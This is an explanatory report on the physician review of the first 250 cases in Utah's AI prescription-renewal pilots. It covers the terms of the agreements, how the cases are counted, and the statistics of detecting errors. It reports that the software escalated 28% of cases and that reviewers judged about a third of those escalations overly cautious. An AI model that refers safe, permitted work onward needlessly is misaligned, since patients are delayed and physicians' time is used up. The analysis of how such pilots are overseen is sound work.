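# Reviewing the first 250 cases: human review samples in the early deployment of AI decision systems

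## Why the first cases are reviewed by people

An AI decision system is software that uses AI to settle individual cases, such as renewing a prescription or granting a benefit. Organisations often have people check every one of a system's first cases, called the initial review batch, before they let it act alone. The best-known example is a Utah pilot with Doctronic, a New York company whose software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot in January 2026. Physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. The pilot was still at this stage in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, noted that a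 physician had to approve every renewal the software proposed.

### One request, from pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a patient in rural Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and has no refills left. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, she opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name on it is hers and queries Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has had the laboratory tests that go with it. It also asks about side effects, other drugs she takes,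 allergies and changes in her health. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case over. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

If the software approves a renewal, a physician licensed in Utah reads the file before the prescription goes out. Under the agreement, the reviewer judges whether the renewal is clinically appropriate, whether the software took the history accurately and screened properly for drug interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned from them. The reviewer works from what the software collected. TechTarget's report on the pilot's early data describes reviewers who withheld agreement because they wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result. But if our patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the spring that none of the questions brought out, the physician may find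 no problem in her file either. This is one reason the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to make access to a patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot.

The physician who reads the apixaban file before the pharmacy gets the prescription is doing a pre-issuance review. If the physician had read the file a week after the pharmacy dispensed the tablets, that would have been a retrospective review. A spot-check covers only a sample of decisions; the last stage of the Utah agreement is monthly spot-checks of 5 to 10% of renewals. A second Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, follows the same sequence with smaller numbers, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Escalation means the system hands a case to a person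 instead of deciding it.

The system can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval occurs when it approves a case it should have refused or escalated, such as renewing the blood thinner of a patient with an undetected ulcer. Over-caution occurs when it refuses or escalates a case it could safely have approved, such as sending a patient to a physician over a blood-pressure tablet she has taken without trouble for ten years. A wrong approval can injure someone, while over-caution mostly takes up physician time, although a patient who waits too long for an answer may miss doses. A single agreement rate, the share of reviewed decisions with which the reviewer agrees, would combine the two errors, and the agreement sensibly requires Doctronic to report the rate for approvals separately from the rate for refusals.

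### Protection, measurement and repair

People involved in the pilot and people reporting on it give different reasons for the review. The agreement has a physician review the first 250 patients' prescriptions "in order to ensure patient safety". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the purpose is to validate the AI's performance. Adam Oskowitz, the surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers have found it too cautious. The review therefore protects the people in the batch, measures how often the system errs, and finds faults that engineers can fix. One batch can serve all three purposes to some extent, but each purpose alone would call for a different design.

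To protect patients, reviewers must check every case before the decision takes effect. The cases need not be typical, since a patient with a rare combination of illnesses needs the check at least as much as anyone else. Retrospective review is a poor substitute because the shortest renewal lasts 30 days, and a patient whose file a physician reads a month later may already have taken the whole supply. A random 10% spot-check would leave about nine in ten wrong approvals unread. Reviewers should also object readily, because a needless phone call does much less harm than a missed bleed. This protection ends with the batch, and patient 251 benefits only from what the reviewers learned about the system from the first 250 cases.

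Measurement estimates how often the system will go wrong on future cases, so the cases in the batch must resemble those to come. The first 250 patients may not, because early users of a web service may well be younger, healthier or more comfortable with online forms than later ones. Measurement also requires unbiased reviewers, preferably ones who reach their own decision before they learn the software's. In Utah, the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, and they review the software's decision.

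A reviewer's caution protects patients, but it also adds to the count of disagreements. If a physician asks for one more test to be safe, the case counts as a disagreement even if the renewal was sound. This has already happened in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information and thought most of the requests unnecessary. The disagreement rate is therefore not an error rate, and it could overstate wrong approvals, or understate them if reviewers miss errors.

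Varied and difficult cases are the most useful for repair. The agreement's drug list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Common drugs will account for most of the cases, and some of the others may never appear. An engineer looking for faults would therefore seek out difficult cases, such as a patient on three interacting medicines, a smudged label, or a man who claims to have had a blood test that he skipped. The state has some evidence from this kind of search. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot, an outside red team (testers who deliberately attack a system) found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, while the office judged that the guardrails substantially limit harm to typical users. Such a test is good for finding weak points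 but nearly useless for estimating an error rate, because ordinary patients do not behave like attackers.

Repairs also interfere with measurement in another way. If engineers fix one fault after case 100 and another after case 180, the 250 cases describe three versions of the software, and the version that will operate without review has been tested on only 70 of them. Leaving patients exposed to a known fault to keep the count clean would be indefensible. It would be better to make the repairs, then restart the count on a version that stays unchanged. The Utah agreement counts patients processed through the system while also providing for regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings.

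### Why tests before launch are not enough

Doctronic had already tested its software and cited the results in its proposal to the state. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive urgent-care encounters from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the software, which wrote a clinical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received that note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. A language model then compared the two notes and rated the top diagnosis as the same in 405 cases (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%). All the authors own equity in Doctronic, and KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that the paper had no independent review.

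Hayat and colleagues write that the findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow patients up to see who was right, and they acknowledge that reading the software's note first may have biased clinicians towards its answer. One of their examples suggests how strong that bias could be. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The software listed a viral infection first and proposed a strep test, with amoxicillin if strep was confirmed. The clinician recorded that her daughter had been diagnosed with strep days earlier, and decided to treat for strep. The language model scored the diagnoses as different and the plans as aligned. But the plan section of the clinician's note contains little more than a statement that the clinician went over the "plan of care from intake" with the patient, and the intake appears to be the software's own work. The match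 between the plans is weak evidence because the clinician's plan seems to refer back to the software's.

The 81% agreement figure, however, is probably too low. A physician reviewed 97 pairs in which the language model had found no match on the top diagnosis (405 matches should leave 95, and the paper does not explain the difference). In 36 of them, the diagnoses were the same but worded differently, and counting these as matches would raise agreement to about 88%. Of the other 61, the physician preferred the software's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in 17. But this was one person's judgement, and the physician could tell within a few pairs which notes the software had written.

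A bigger difficulty is that the study tested a different task. Urgent care involves diagnosing new complaints, and the most common condition in the sample was acute sinusitis. Renewing a prescription involves deciding whether a drug that someone already takes is still right for them, which may depend on an overdue blood test or a second medicine that another doctor has added. Software could be very good at recognising sinusitis and poor at noticing the overdue test. A clinician also saw all 500 patients after the software did, but once renewals become autonomous, the pharmacist may be the only professional between the software and the patient.

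Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. That seems right, because Doctronic could have run the software on past renewal requests, at no risk to anyone, and compared its decisions with those of physicians. Reviewers would then have had less to discover in the first batch.

Even if the software had first been tested on old records, human review of its first cases would still have had something to discover. Old records contain the answers patients gave to a doctor's office, whereas the software asks its own questions, and patients who want their pills may shade their replies. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions the worry that patients with addictions could manipulate the system, even though the pilot excludes commonly abused drugs. Research on medical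 AI has the same gap. According to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), most studies of medical agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps, rely on public datasets, past records, simulations or limited expert evaluation. Another review, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), warns that a model that scores well on a static test may still collapse when it has to use tools and hold a long conversation. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark that simulates whole consultations, says the benchmark was not built to replace prospective validation, which means testing on new patients as they arrive.

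### Whether the review should ever end

Checking every case protects patients better than any sample can, so ending the practice needs a justification. Doctronic's founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz (2026), offer one in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*. They cite a wait of more than three weeks for a primary care appointment and a projected shortage of 120,000 physicians by 2030. If a physician must read every renewal of a statin (a cholesterol drug) for a stable patient, they argue, society has accepted the shortage as permanent. They add that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

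Faster renewals could prevent far fewer deaths than that last number suggests. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, and he included people who cannot afford the drug. Thirty percent of the deaths would be 37,500, and faster renewals could prevent only some of those. It is unknown whether the software prevents any. About three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged on its status page that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcome measures belong to later phases.

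Permanent review also has practical drawbacks. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. Four dollars seems too little to pay for a careful reading of every file for long. Review also causes delays, since a patient who applies at two in the morning gets the software's answer within minutes but then has to wait until a doctor is available. Reviewers also get fatigued. A physician who has agreed with the last hundred approvals will probably read the next one less closely, so the review could become a formality that still takes up the physician's time.

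Many physicians nevertheless think that a licensed person should stay responsible for every case. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) quotes the Utah Academy of Family Physicians as saying that human involvement "is still necessary to truly guarantee appropriate healthcare". Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board but was speaking for himself, told KSL that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, describes a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which the clinician must then decide whether to attribute to the drug. In a commentary summarised in Stanford Law School's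 *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, observes that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups on other matters, a purpose that automated renewal would not serve even if the software never erred.

Requiring a licensed person to be responsible means requiring someone to look at each case and someone to answer for it. The Utah agreement allows these to be separated. A clinician working for Doctronic can be the named prescriber on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient, so a prescription can carry a licensed name without reflecting a licensed person's judgement. The state agrees not to enforce certain conduct rules against the clinician for lending the name. It is also unsettled whether this arrangement is lawful. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal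 and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on whether AI prescribing conflicts with federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens at an ordinary renewal. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, permanent review would hold the software to a stricter standard than many doctors now meet. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he did not think the task was necessarily risky. If Smith's experience is more typical, patients lose something real when the physician is removed. Both sides may be right about different drugs. Pavelle and Oskowitz use the example of a statin for a stable patient, while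 Smith uses blood thinners, which become dangerous when a patient starts to bleed internally. A state could allow statin renewals without physician review and still require it for blood thinners. But to base that decision on evidence, it would need error rates for each kind of drug, and 250 patients across some 190 medicines will supply very few of them.

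## The Utah agreements and the number 250

How much the first batch can show about any one drug depends on what Utah and Doctronic agreed to count. The state has changed the counting rule since the contract was signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and Doctronic signed the 12-month contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, about ten weeks before the state announced the pilot. The contract has three schedules: Schedule A lists the rules that the division will not enforce, Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal, which the contract makes binding, and Schedule C lists the drugs. The number 250 appears only in Schedule B.

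### What the signed text requires

Phase One, the pre-issuance review, covers the "first 250 patients processed through the system". In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends its approvals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards. Phase Three combines the monthly spot-checks of 5 to 10% with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and clinical outcomes.

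The biggest change for patients comes at the start of Phase Two. Patient 251 is the first to get a prescription that no physician has read, although the pharmacist may still query it. The agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective review. In April 2026, Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd, who head the two state bodies, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board that a clinician must review a Phase Two renewal "soon after" its issue. Their response, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describes only Phase Three as semi-autonomous, which understates how much independence the software gains at patient 251.

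In both Phase One and Phase Two, reviewers judge the renewal decision, the history, the interaction screening and the clinical reasoning. The agreement has no rule for combining these four judgements into a verdict. A physician might think that the software was right to renew a blood-pressure tablet but should have asked about a cough. One reviewer would record that as agreement and another as disagreement, so the agreement rate would partly reflect individual reviewers' habits.

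It is also unclear whether the batch includes refusals. One passage requires a physician to review "the prescription" before it goes to the pharmacy, and a refused request produces no prescription. But another requires review of every renewal decision. Refusals are probably included, because Doctronic must tell the state how many acceptances and how many denials its physicians reviewed.

The company must also report on seven benchmarks. Three apply from the start:

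- the share of eligible requests that the software approves without modification
- the concordance rate between the software and the reviewing physician
- the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system successfully

Phase Two adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase Three adds the time from request to pharmacy and a Net Promoter Score, a survey measure of how likely customers are to recommend a service.

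None of the seven benchmarks has a target. The only general standard in the agreement is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, which the agreement does not define. For some benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a higher number is better. The approval rate could rise because the software has become better at recognising safe renewals or because it is approving more unsafe ones, and pharmacists who never escalate may be satisfied or may be too busy to call. Only the concordance rate bears directly on wrong approvals, and the agreement provides no way to decide whether Doctronic would have failed if physicians disagreed with one renewal in five.

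The signed text also sets no minimum duration for Phase One and does not make Phase Two conditional on results, so read literally, it lets the pilot advance on the case count alone. State officials have not read it that way. Steinagel and Boyd told the board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the move requires the office's approval. The office can insist on this because the agreement requires Doctronic to follow any further safeguards the office prescribes and lets the office end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Utah can therefore hold the pilot in Phase One for as long as the contract runs. But the signed text does not commit the office to a threshold. The office could approve the move at 90% agreement or withhold approval at 99%, and neither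 Doctronic nor the public could cite a required figure to challenge the decision.

### No published reason for 250

Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published an explanation of how they arrived at 250. None appears in the agreement, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, in the office's FAQ or in the letter to the licensing board. The office's guide for applicants, *Regulatory Relief Process*, sets no batch size. Someone may still have worked out the number. Steinagel and Boyd mention that the medical professionals who vetted the pilot suggested many changes, and that the parties adopted many of them. The office also classifies a company's application as a protected record, so an argument for 250 could exist in papers the public cannot see.

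The state has been clearer about what the review is for. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. Steinagel and Boyd declined the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's reply, they argued that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. They were defending the review as protection for patients, which gives no reason to stop at 250, since patient 251 needs protection as much as patient 250 did. To derive a number, the parties would have had to decide what the batch should establish, for example that fewer than 2% of approvals are wrong, and how confident they wanted to be. The agreement specifies neither an error rate nor a confidence level.

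The later pilots suggest that the state reused 250 because it was a convenient round number. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, also has a first batch of 250 and a second of 1,000. The department contrasts Legion's narrow list of drugs with Doctronic's broad one, so the two companies would be unlikely to have the same pair of numbers if the state had based them on the number of drugs or the harm a wrong renewal could do. Nolla Health, the acne company, has batches of 100 and 400, also a ratio of one to four.

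Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first hundred patients are "really critically important" because they give the company a chance to do live what it had already tested on more than 10,000 cases. This is a good reason to have a first batch, but it doesn't explain why the batch should be 100 patients rather than 50 or 500.

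### Patients, prescriptions and medication groups

Early accounts of the Doctronic pilot disagreed about what the 250 were. A Healthesystems trade note followed the signed text and described a review of the first 250 patients. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), published by the law firm Hooper Lundy eight days after the announcement, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, also gives 250 renewals per class. Schedule C sorts its 192 entries into nine classes, so the law firms' version implies 9 × 250 = 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

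The law firms were wrong about the signed text, but the rule is now close to their version. The pilot originally advanced once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in total. By late October 2026, the office's FAQ described an amendment under which each "medication group" advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office does not define the groups. If they are the nine classes of Schedule C, pharmacies must fill 2,250 prescriptions for all of them to advance.

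It is unclear when the parties made the change. The law firms were already describing a count by class in early 2026, so the amendment may only have written down how some of those involved expected the pilot to run. An undated set of slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, points to a later date. The slides list several changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, but no change to the phases. The FAQ lists the new counting rule and two removed drugs, butalbital (a headache medicine) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat). If the slides listed every change made by then, the amendment came after the slides.

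Counting by group gives some drugs far more scrutiny than others, because the classes in Schedule C vary so much in size.

| Class in the signed drug list | Drugs | Average prescriptions per drug in a batch of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | 5 |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | 6 |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | 8 |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | 12 |
| Women's health | 15 | 17 |
| Metabolic | 12 | 21 |
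| Eyes | 8 | 31 |
| Men's health | 7 | 36 |
| Blood thinners | 5 | 50 |

Blood thinners gain the most, which is welcome because they can be dangerous, although a few popular drugs could still dominate the 250. The class for inflammation and pain gains much less. It contains ibuprofen, asthma inhalers, steroid tablets, a mouthwash for gum disease and hydroxychloroquine, which treats lupus. Its batch could consist largely of allergy tablets and inhalers, and the whole class, including hydroxychloroquine, would then be eligible for renewal without prior review. Grouping drugs for this purpose is only useful if they can go wrong in similar ways, and these drugs have little in common besides being listed in the same class.

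The amended rule also counts filled prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. A patient who takes three heart drugs may account for three prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions could come from as few as 84 people if everyone took three. If the software misunderstood one such patient's history, the same mistake could affect three of the reviewed cases. However, counting filled prescriptions is better for measuring wrong approvals, because it excludes patients whose requests the software refuses, who would count as processed under the signed text. If the software escalated one request in five, a batch of 250 patients with one request each would contain about 200 approvals, whereas 250 filled prescriptions are all approvals.

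But when a reviewing physician blocks an unsafe approval, the pharmacy never fills the prescription. A literal reading of the rule therefore excludes from the 250 the cases in which the review caught a mistake. This does no harm if the office calculates agreement over every case that physicians reviewed. If it looked only at the 250 filled prescriptions in a group, it would leave out every renewal that the reviewers stopped.

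Groups will also advance at different speeds. A patient who takes a statin and uses drops for glaucoma might get the statin renewed at once while the drops wait for a physician. Some groups may never reach 250 before the pilot ends. The original term ended in October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that it must decide on any continuation and that renewal is not automatic. The signed text allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows up to two.

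The amendment leaves some doubt about Phase Two. Dinsmore's note, which was online by February 2026, goes straight from the first 250 renewals in each class to a random sample of about 10%, omitting the review of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. The note probably compresses the agreement's last two phases. In April, Steinagel and Boyd still described a Phase Two in which clinicians review renewals after issue, with random sampling only in Phase Three, and the FAQ's summary of changes does not mention dropping Phase Two. It is also unclear from the summary whether the 1,000 now applies to each group. If it does, and there are nine groups, physicians would have to review 9,000 more cases before every group moved to random sampling.

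### The later pilots

Utah has approved four more health pilots since Doctronic's. Legion's was the first of the four. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported its signing in April. Legion's software may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and the Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, signs of mania and pregnancy among the findings that require immediate referral to a clinician. Nolla began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on 5 October. The other two companies are August AI, which would renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would provide pelvic-floor therapy. According to HealthDay, both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

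The table compares the terms. A dash marks a term that is missing from the state's summaries and the press reports on that pilot, though the signed agreements may include some of the missing terms. The pass mark is the result a company needs to leave pre-issuance review.

| Pilot | Pre-issuance review | Retrospective review | Spot-checks | Minimum duration | Pass mark | Who approves the advance |
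|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | None | None | Not stated |
| Doctronic, as amended | First 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | — | — | — | — | Office of AI Policy |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | — | Above 98% agreement | — |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, two physicians each | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% monthly | — | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | State, on application |
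| August AI | Every refill in the first phase; number — | — | — | — | — | Regulators, in writing |
| Expect Fitness | — | — | — | — | — | Regulators, in writing |

Legion's terms closely resemble Doctronic's but add pass marks. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. The next stage requires more than 99% agreement over 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine. The department's summary does not define a disagreement, so it is unclear whether a physician who only wants one more question answered counts as disagreeing.

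Nolla's 95% pass mark comes from the general stages that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out for care pathway pilots, in which software assesses a patient and recommends treatment. This mark allows five disagreements in 100 cases, such as a reviewer preferring a different cream. The software must also have missed no hard stops, which are conditions that require it to halt or hand the case to a person. For Nolla, these include pregnancy, severe acne and an age under 18, so a single prescription for a pregnant patient would keep it from advancing.

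The sources on Nolla are not fully consistent. The office requires this record "across hundreds of cases", but HealthDay reports a first stage of only 100 patients, which would be too few unless each patient produced several cases. Fadul gave KSL a figure of about 500 for the next stage, while HealthDay reports 400. He may have meant the running total.

The office considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one, yet Nolla's first batch is smaller than Doctronic's. The mildness of the creams partly explains this, and each case is reviewed more thoroughly. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* confirms that two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription in the first stage, for a total of 200 readings for 100 patients. HealthDay adds that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's signed agreement requires neither a second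 reader nor an outside overseer.

Under the office's rules for care pathway pilots, Nolla must report a severe adverse event or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes that it learns of, but its signed agreement sets no deadline and does not provide for an automatic return to Phase One, so the state would have to intervene.

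The office's description of its general practice now goes further than its first contract. According to the FAQ, a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Doctronic's signed agreement sets no such rate. The office's guide for applicants also expects companies to publish the date of each phase change with the benchmark results that triggered it. Companies should also compare how often physicians disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other. Extended proposals typically run to between 20 and 50 pages, while Doctronic's has ten numbered pages, excluding its appendix.

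Applicants still propose the benchmarks, and the office and the relevant regulator then approve or revise them. According to the slides for the licensing board, about 40 new pilot proposals are awaiting evaluation; each could use a number other than 250.

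## What 250 reviewed cases can and cannot show

A pilot's first batch of reviewed cases, whatever its size, can miss errors by chance. Suppose that a fixed share p of the software's renewal approvals are wrong, that the reviewed approvals are a random draw from all those it will ever make, and that the physician recognises every wrong one. Each reviewed approval is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one approval in 100 is wrong, the chance of finding at least one in 250 cases is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%.

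The table gives the same calculation for other error rates. It includes a sample size of 1,250 because, under Utah's signed agreement, physicians review that many patients' renewals before the pilot moves to spot-checks.

| True rate of wrong approvals | Chance of at least one in 250 cases | Chance of at least one in 1,250 cases | Expected number in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5,000 |
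| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 71% | 99.8% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% | 10 |

### If the reviewers find no errors

A regulator who has just seen 250 cases without a wrong approval needs to know how high the error rate could still be. The usual method is to find the error rate p at which a batch of n cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is very nearly 3/n.

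Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), an article on what they called zero numerators. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading about an operation with no complications. They stated it for samples of more than 30.

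For 250 clean cases, the rule of three puts the upper confidence bound at 3/250, or 1.2%. Over 100,000 renewals, that rate would mean 1,200 wrong approvals. For 1,250 clean cases, the bound is 0.24%, or 240 wrong approvals. A statistics program may give 1.5% instead of 1.2% for the same 250 cases. GraphPad's software manual page *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains why. A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, but with zero errors the lower end is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the interval has 97.5% confidence.

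Two reassuring statements about Doctronic are based on zero counts of this kind. In the proposal that forms part of its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company states that no clinical hallucinations (invented medical facts) occurred in its 500 urgent-care cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. About three months into the pilot, the office stated on its status page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The page does not give the number of renewals, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound for the incident rate. Because a clinician had to authorise every request, the zero count reflects the work of both the software and the clinicians.

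The figure of 1,200 is the number of wrong approvals at the highest error rate that the batch has not ruled out, not a forecast. The 95% confidence level also does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.2%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the review. Laplace's rule of succession treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, and after 250 clean cases it gives an expected rate of 1 in 252, or about 400 wrong approvals in 100,000. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 200.

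Neither prior uses much information about prescriptions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such all-purpose priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever real information is available. For renewals, this could include the software's results on past requests or the rate at which physicians make the same mistakes.

The same paper warns that a cautious bound may backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. Suppose physicians wrongly renew 0.5% of prescriptions. An official who compared that average with the software's upper bound of 1.2% would reject software with no observed mistakes because the batch was small. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that multiplying bounds compounds the pessimism. If an official multiplies the upper bound for wrong approvals by an upper bound for the chance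 that a wrong approval injures someone, the result is more pessimistic than either bound alone. An official can reasonably use the 1.2% bound to ask whether the pilot could tolerate the worst plausible case, but it is a poor basis for comparing the software with doctors.

### If the reviewers find some errors

The rule of three works only when reviewers find no errors. For other counts, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson exact interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If reviewers find k errors in n cases, the upper confidence bound is the error rate at which they would have a 5% chance of finding k or fewer.

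Take a batch of 250 with two wrong approvals. The observed rate is 0.8%. To find the upper bound, try a true rate of 2.5%. At that rate:

- the chance of no errors is 0.975^250, or 0.18%
- the chance of exactly one error is 250 × 0.025 × 0.975^249, or 1.14%
- the chance of exactly two errors is 31,125 × 0.025² × 0.975^248, or 3.65% (31,125 is the number of ways to choose two cases from 250)

These probabilities add up to 4.97%, so the upper bound is very close to 2.5%. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.9%, so two errors in 250 are compatible with anywhere from roughly 100 to nearly 2,900 wrong approvals in 100,000 renewals. The one-sided upper bound is 1.2% with no errors, 1.9% with one, 4.2% with five and 6.7% with ten.

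Utah's first batch will probably contain some errors on a strict count. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare reports that either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If neither physician endorsed 8 of 250 approvals (about 3%), the upper bound on how often both physicians fail to endorse an approval would be 5.7%. The rate of wrong approvals could be a good deal lower.

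At a 72% approval rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce only 180 approvals. Even if all 180 were correct, the upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals would be 1.7%.

### Common faults and rare ones

The software might have two faults. In one renewal in 100, it renews an antihistamine that the patient no longer needs. In one in 10,000, it renews a drug that will kill the patient. Over 100,000 renewals, the first fault would waste about 1,000 prescriptions and the second would kill about ten people. A batch of 250 renewals has a 92% chance of including at least one example of the first fault and a 2.5% chance of including one of the second.

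Grave errors in renewals are likely to be rare because they usually require several things to coincide. Suppose 3% of requests are for blood thinners, and 1% of those patients have started to bleed internally since their last appointment. Such patients would account for 3 in 10,000 requests, so there is a 93% chance that the batch of 250 includes none. The batch would then provide no evidence about how the software handles them, however carefully the physicians reviewed it. About 30 of every 100,000 requests would come from such patients.

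Reviewing 250 cases is plenty to find common faults. If the software mistook slow-release tablets for ordinary ones in 3% of cases, the reviewers could expect to see seven or eight examples, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Several examples would also help engineers work out what the affected cases have in common.

The batch also measures over-caution well. TechTarget reports that the software escalated 28% of cases and that physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. In a batch of 250, that would be about 22 of 70 escalations, with a two-sided interval from 21% to 44%. This is precise enough for Doctronic to conclude that it has a problem worth working on, but over-caution is the less dangerous error, and the batch measures the more dangerous one less well.

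Grading the disagreements by seriousness helps only a little. Doctronic rated the early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that all of them fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". But 91% agreement on 180 approvals leaves only about 16 disagreements to grade. If one disagreement in 50 involved a grave error, a set of 16 would contain no grave errors 72% of the time.

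A bad case is much more informative than a good one. No number of sound renewals can rule out a fatal mistake, but a single renewal that would have killed a patient proves that the software can make one, and engineers can start looking for the cause the same day.

### One or two cases per drug

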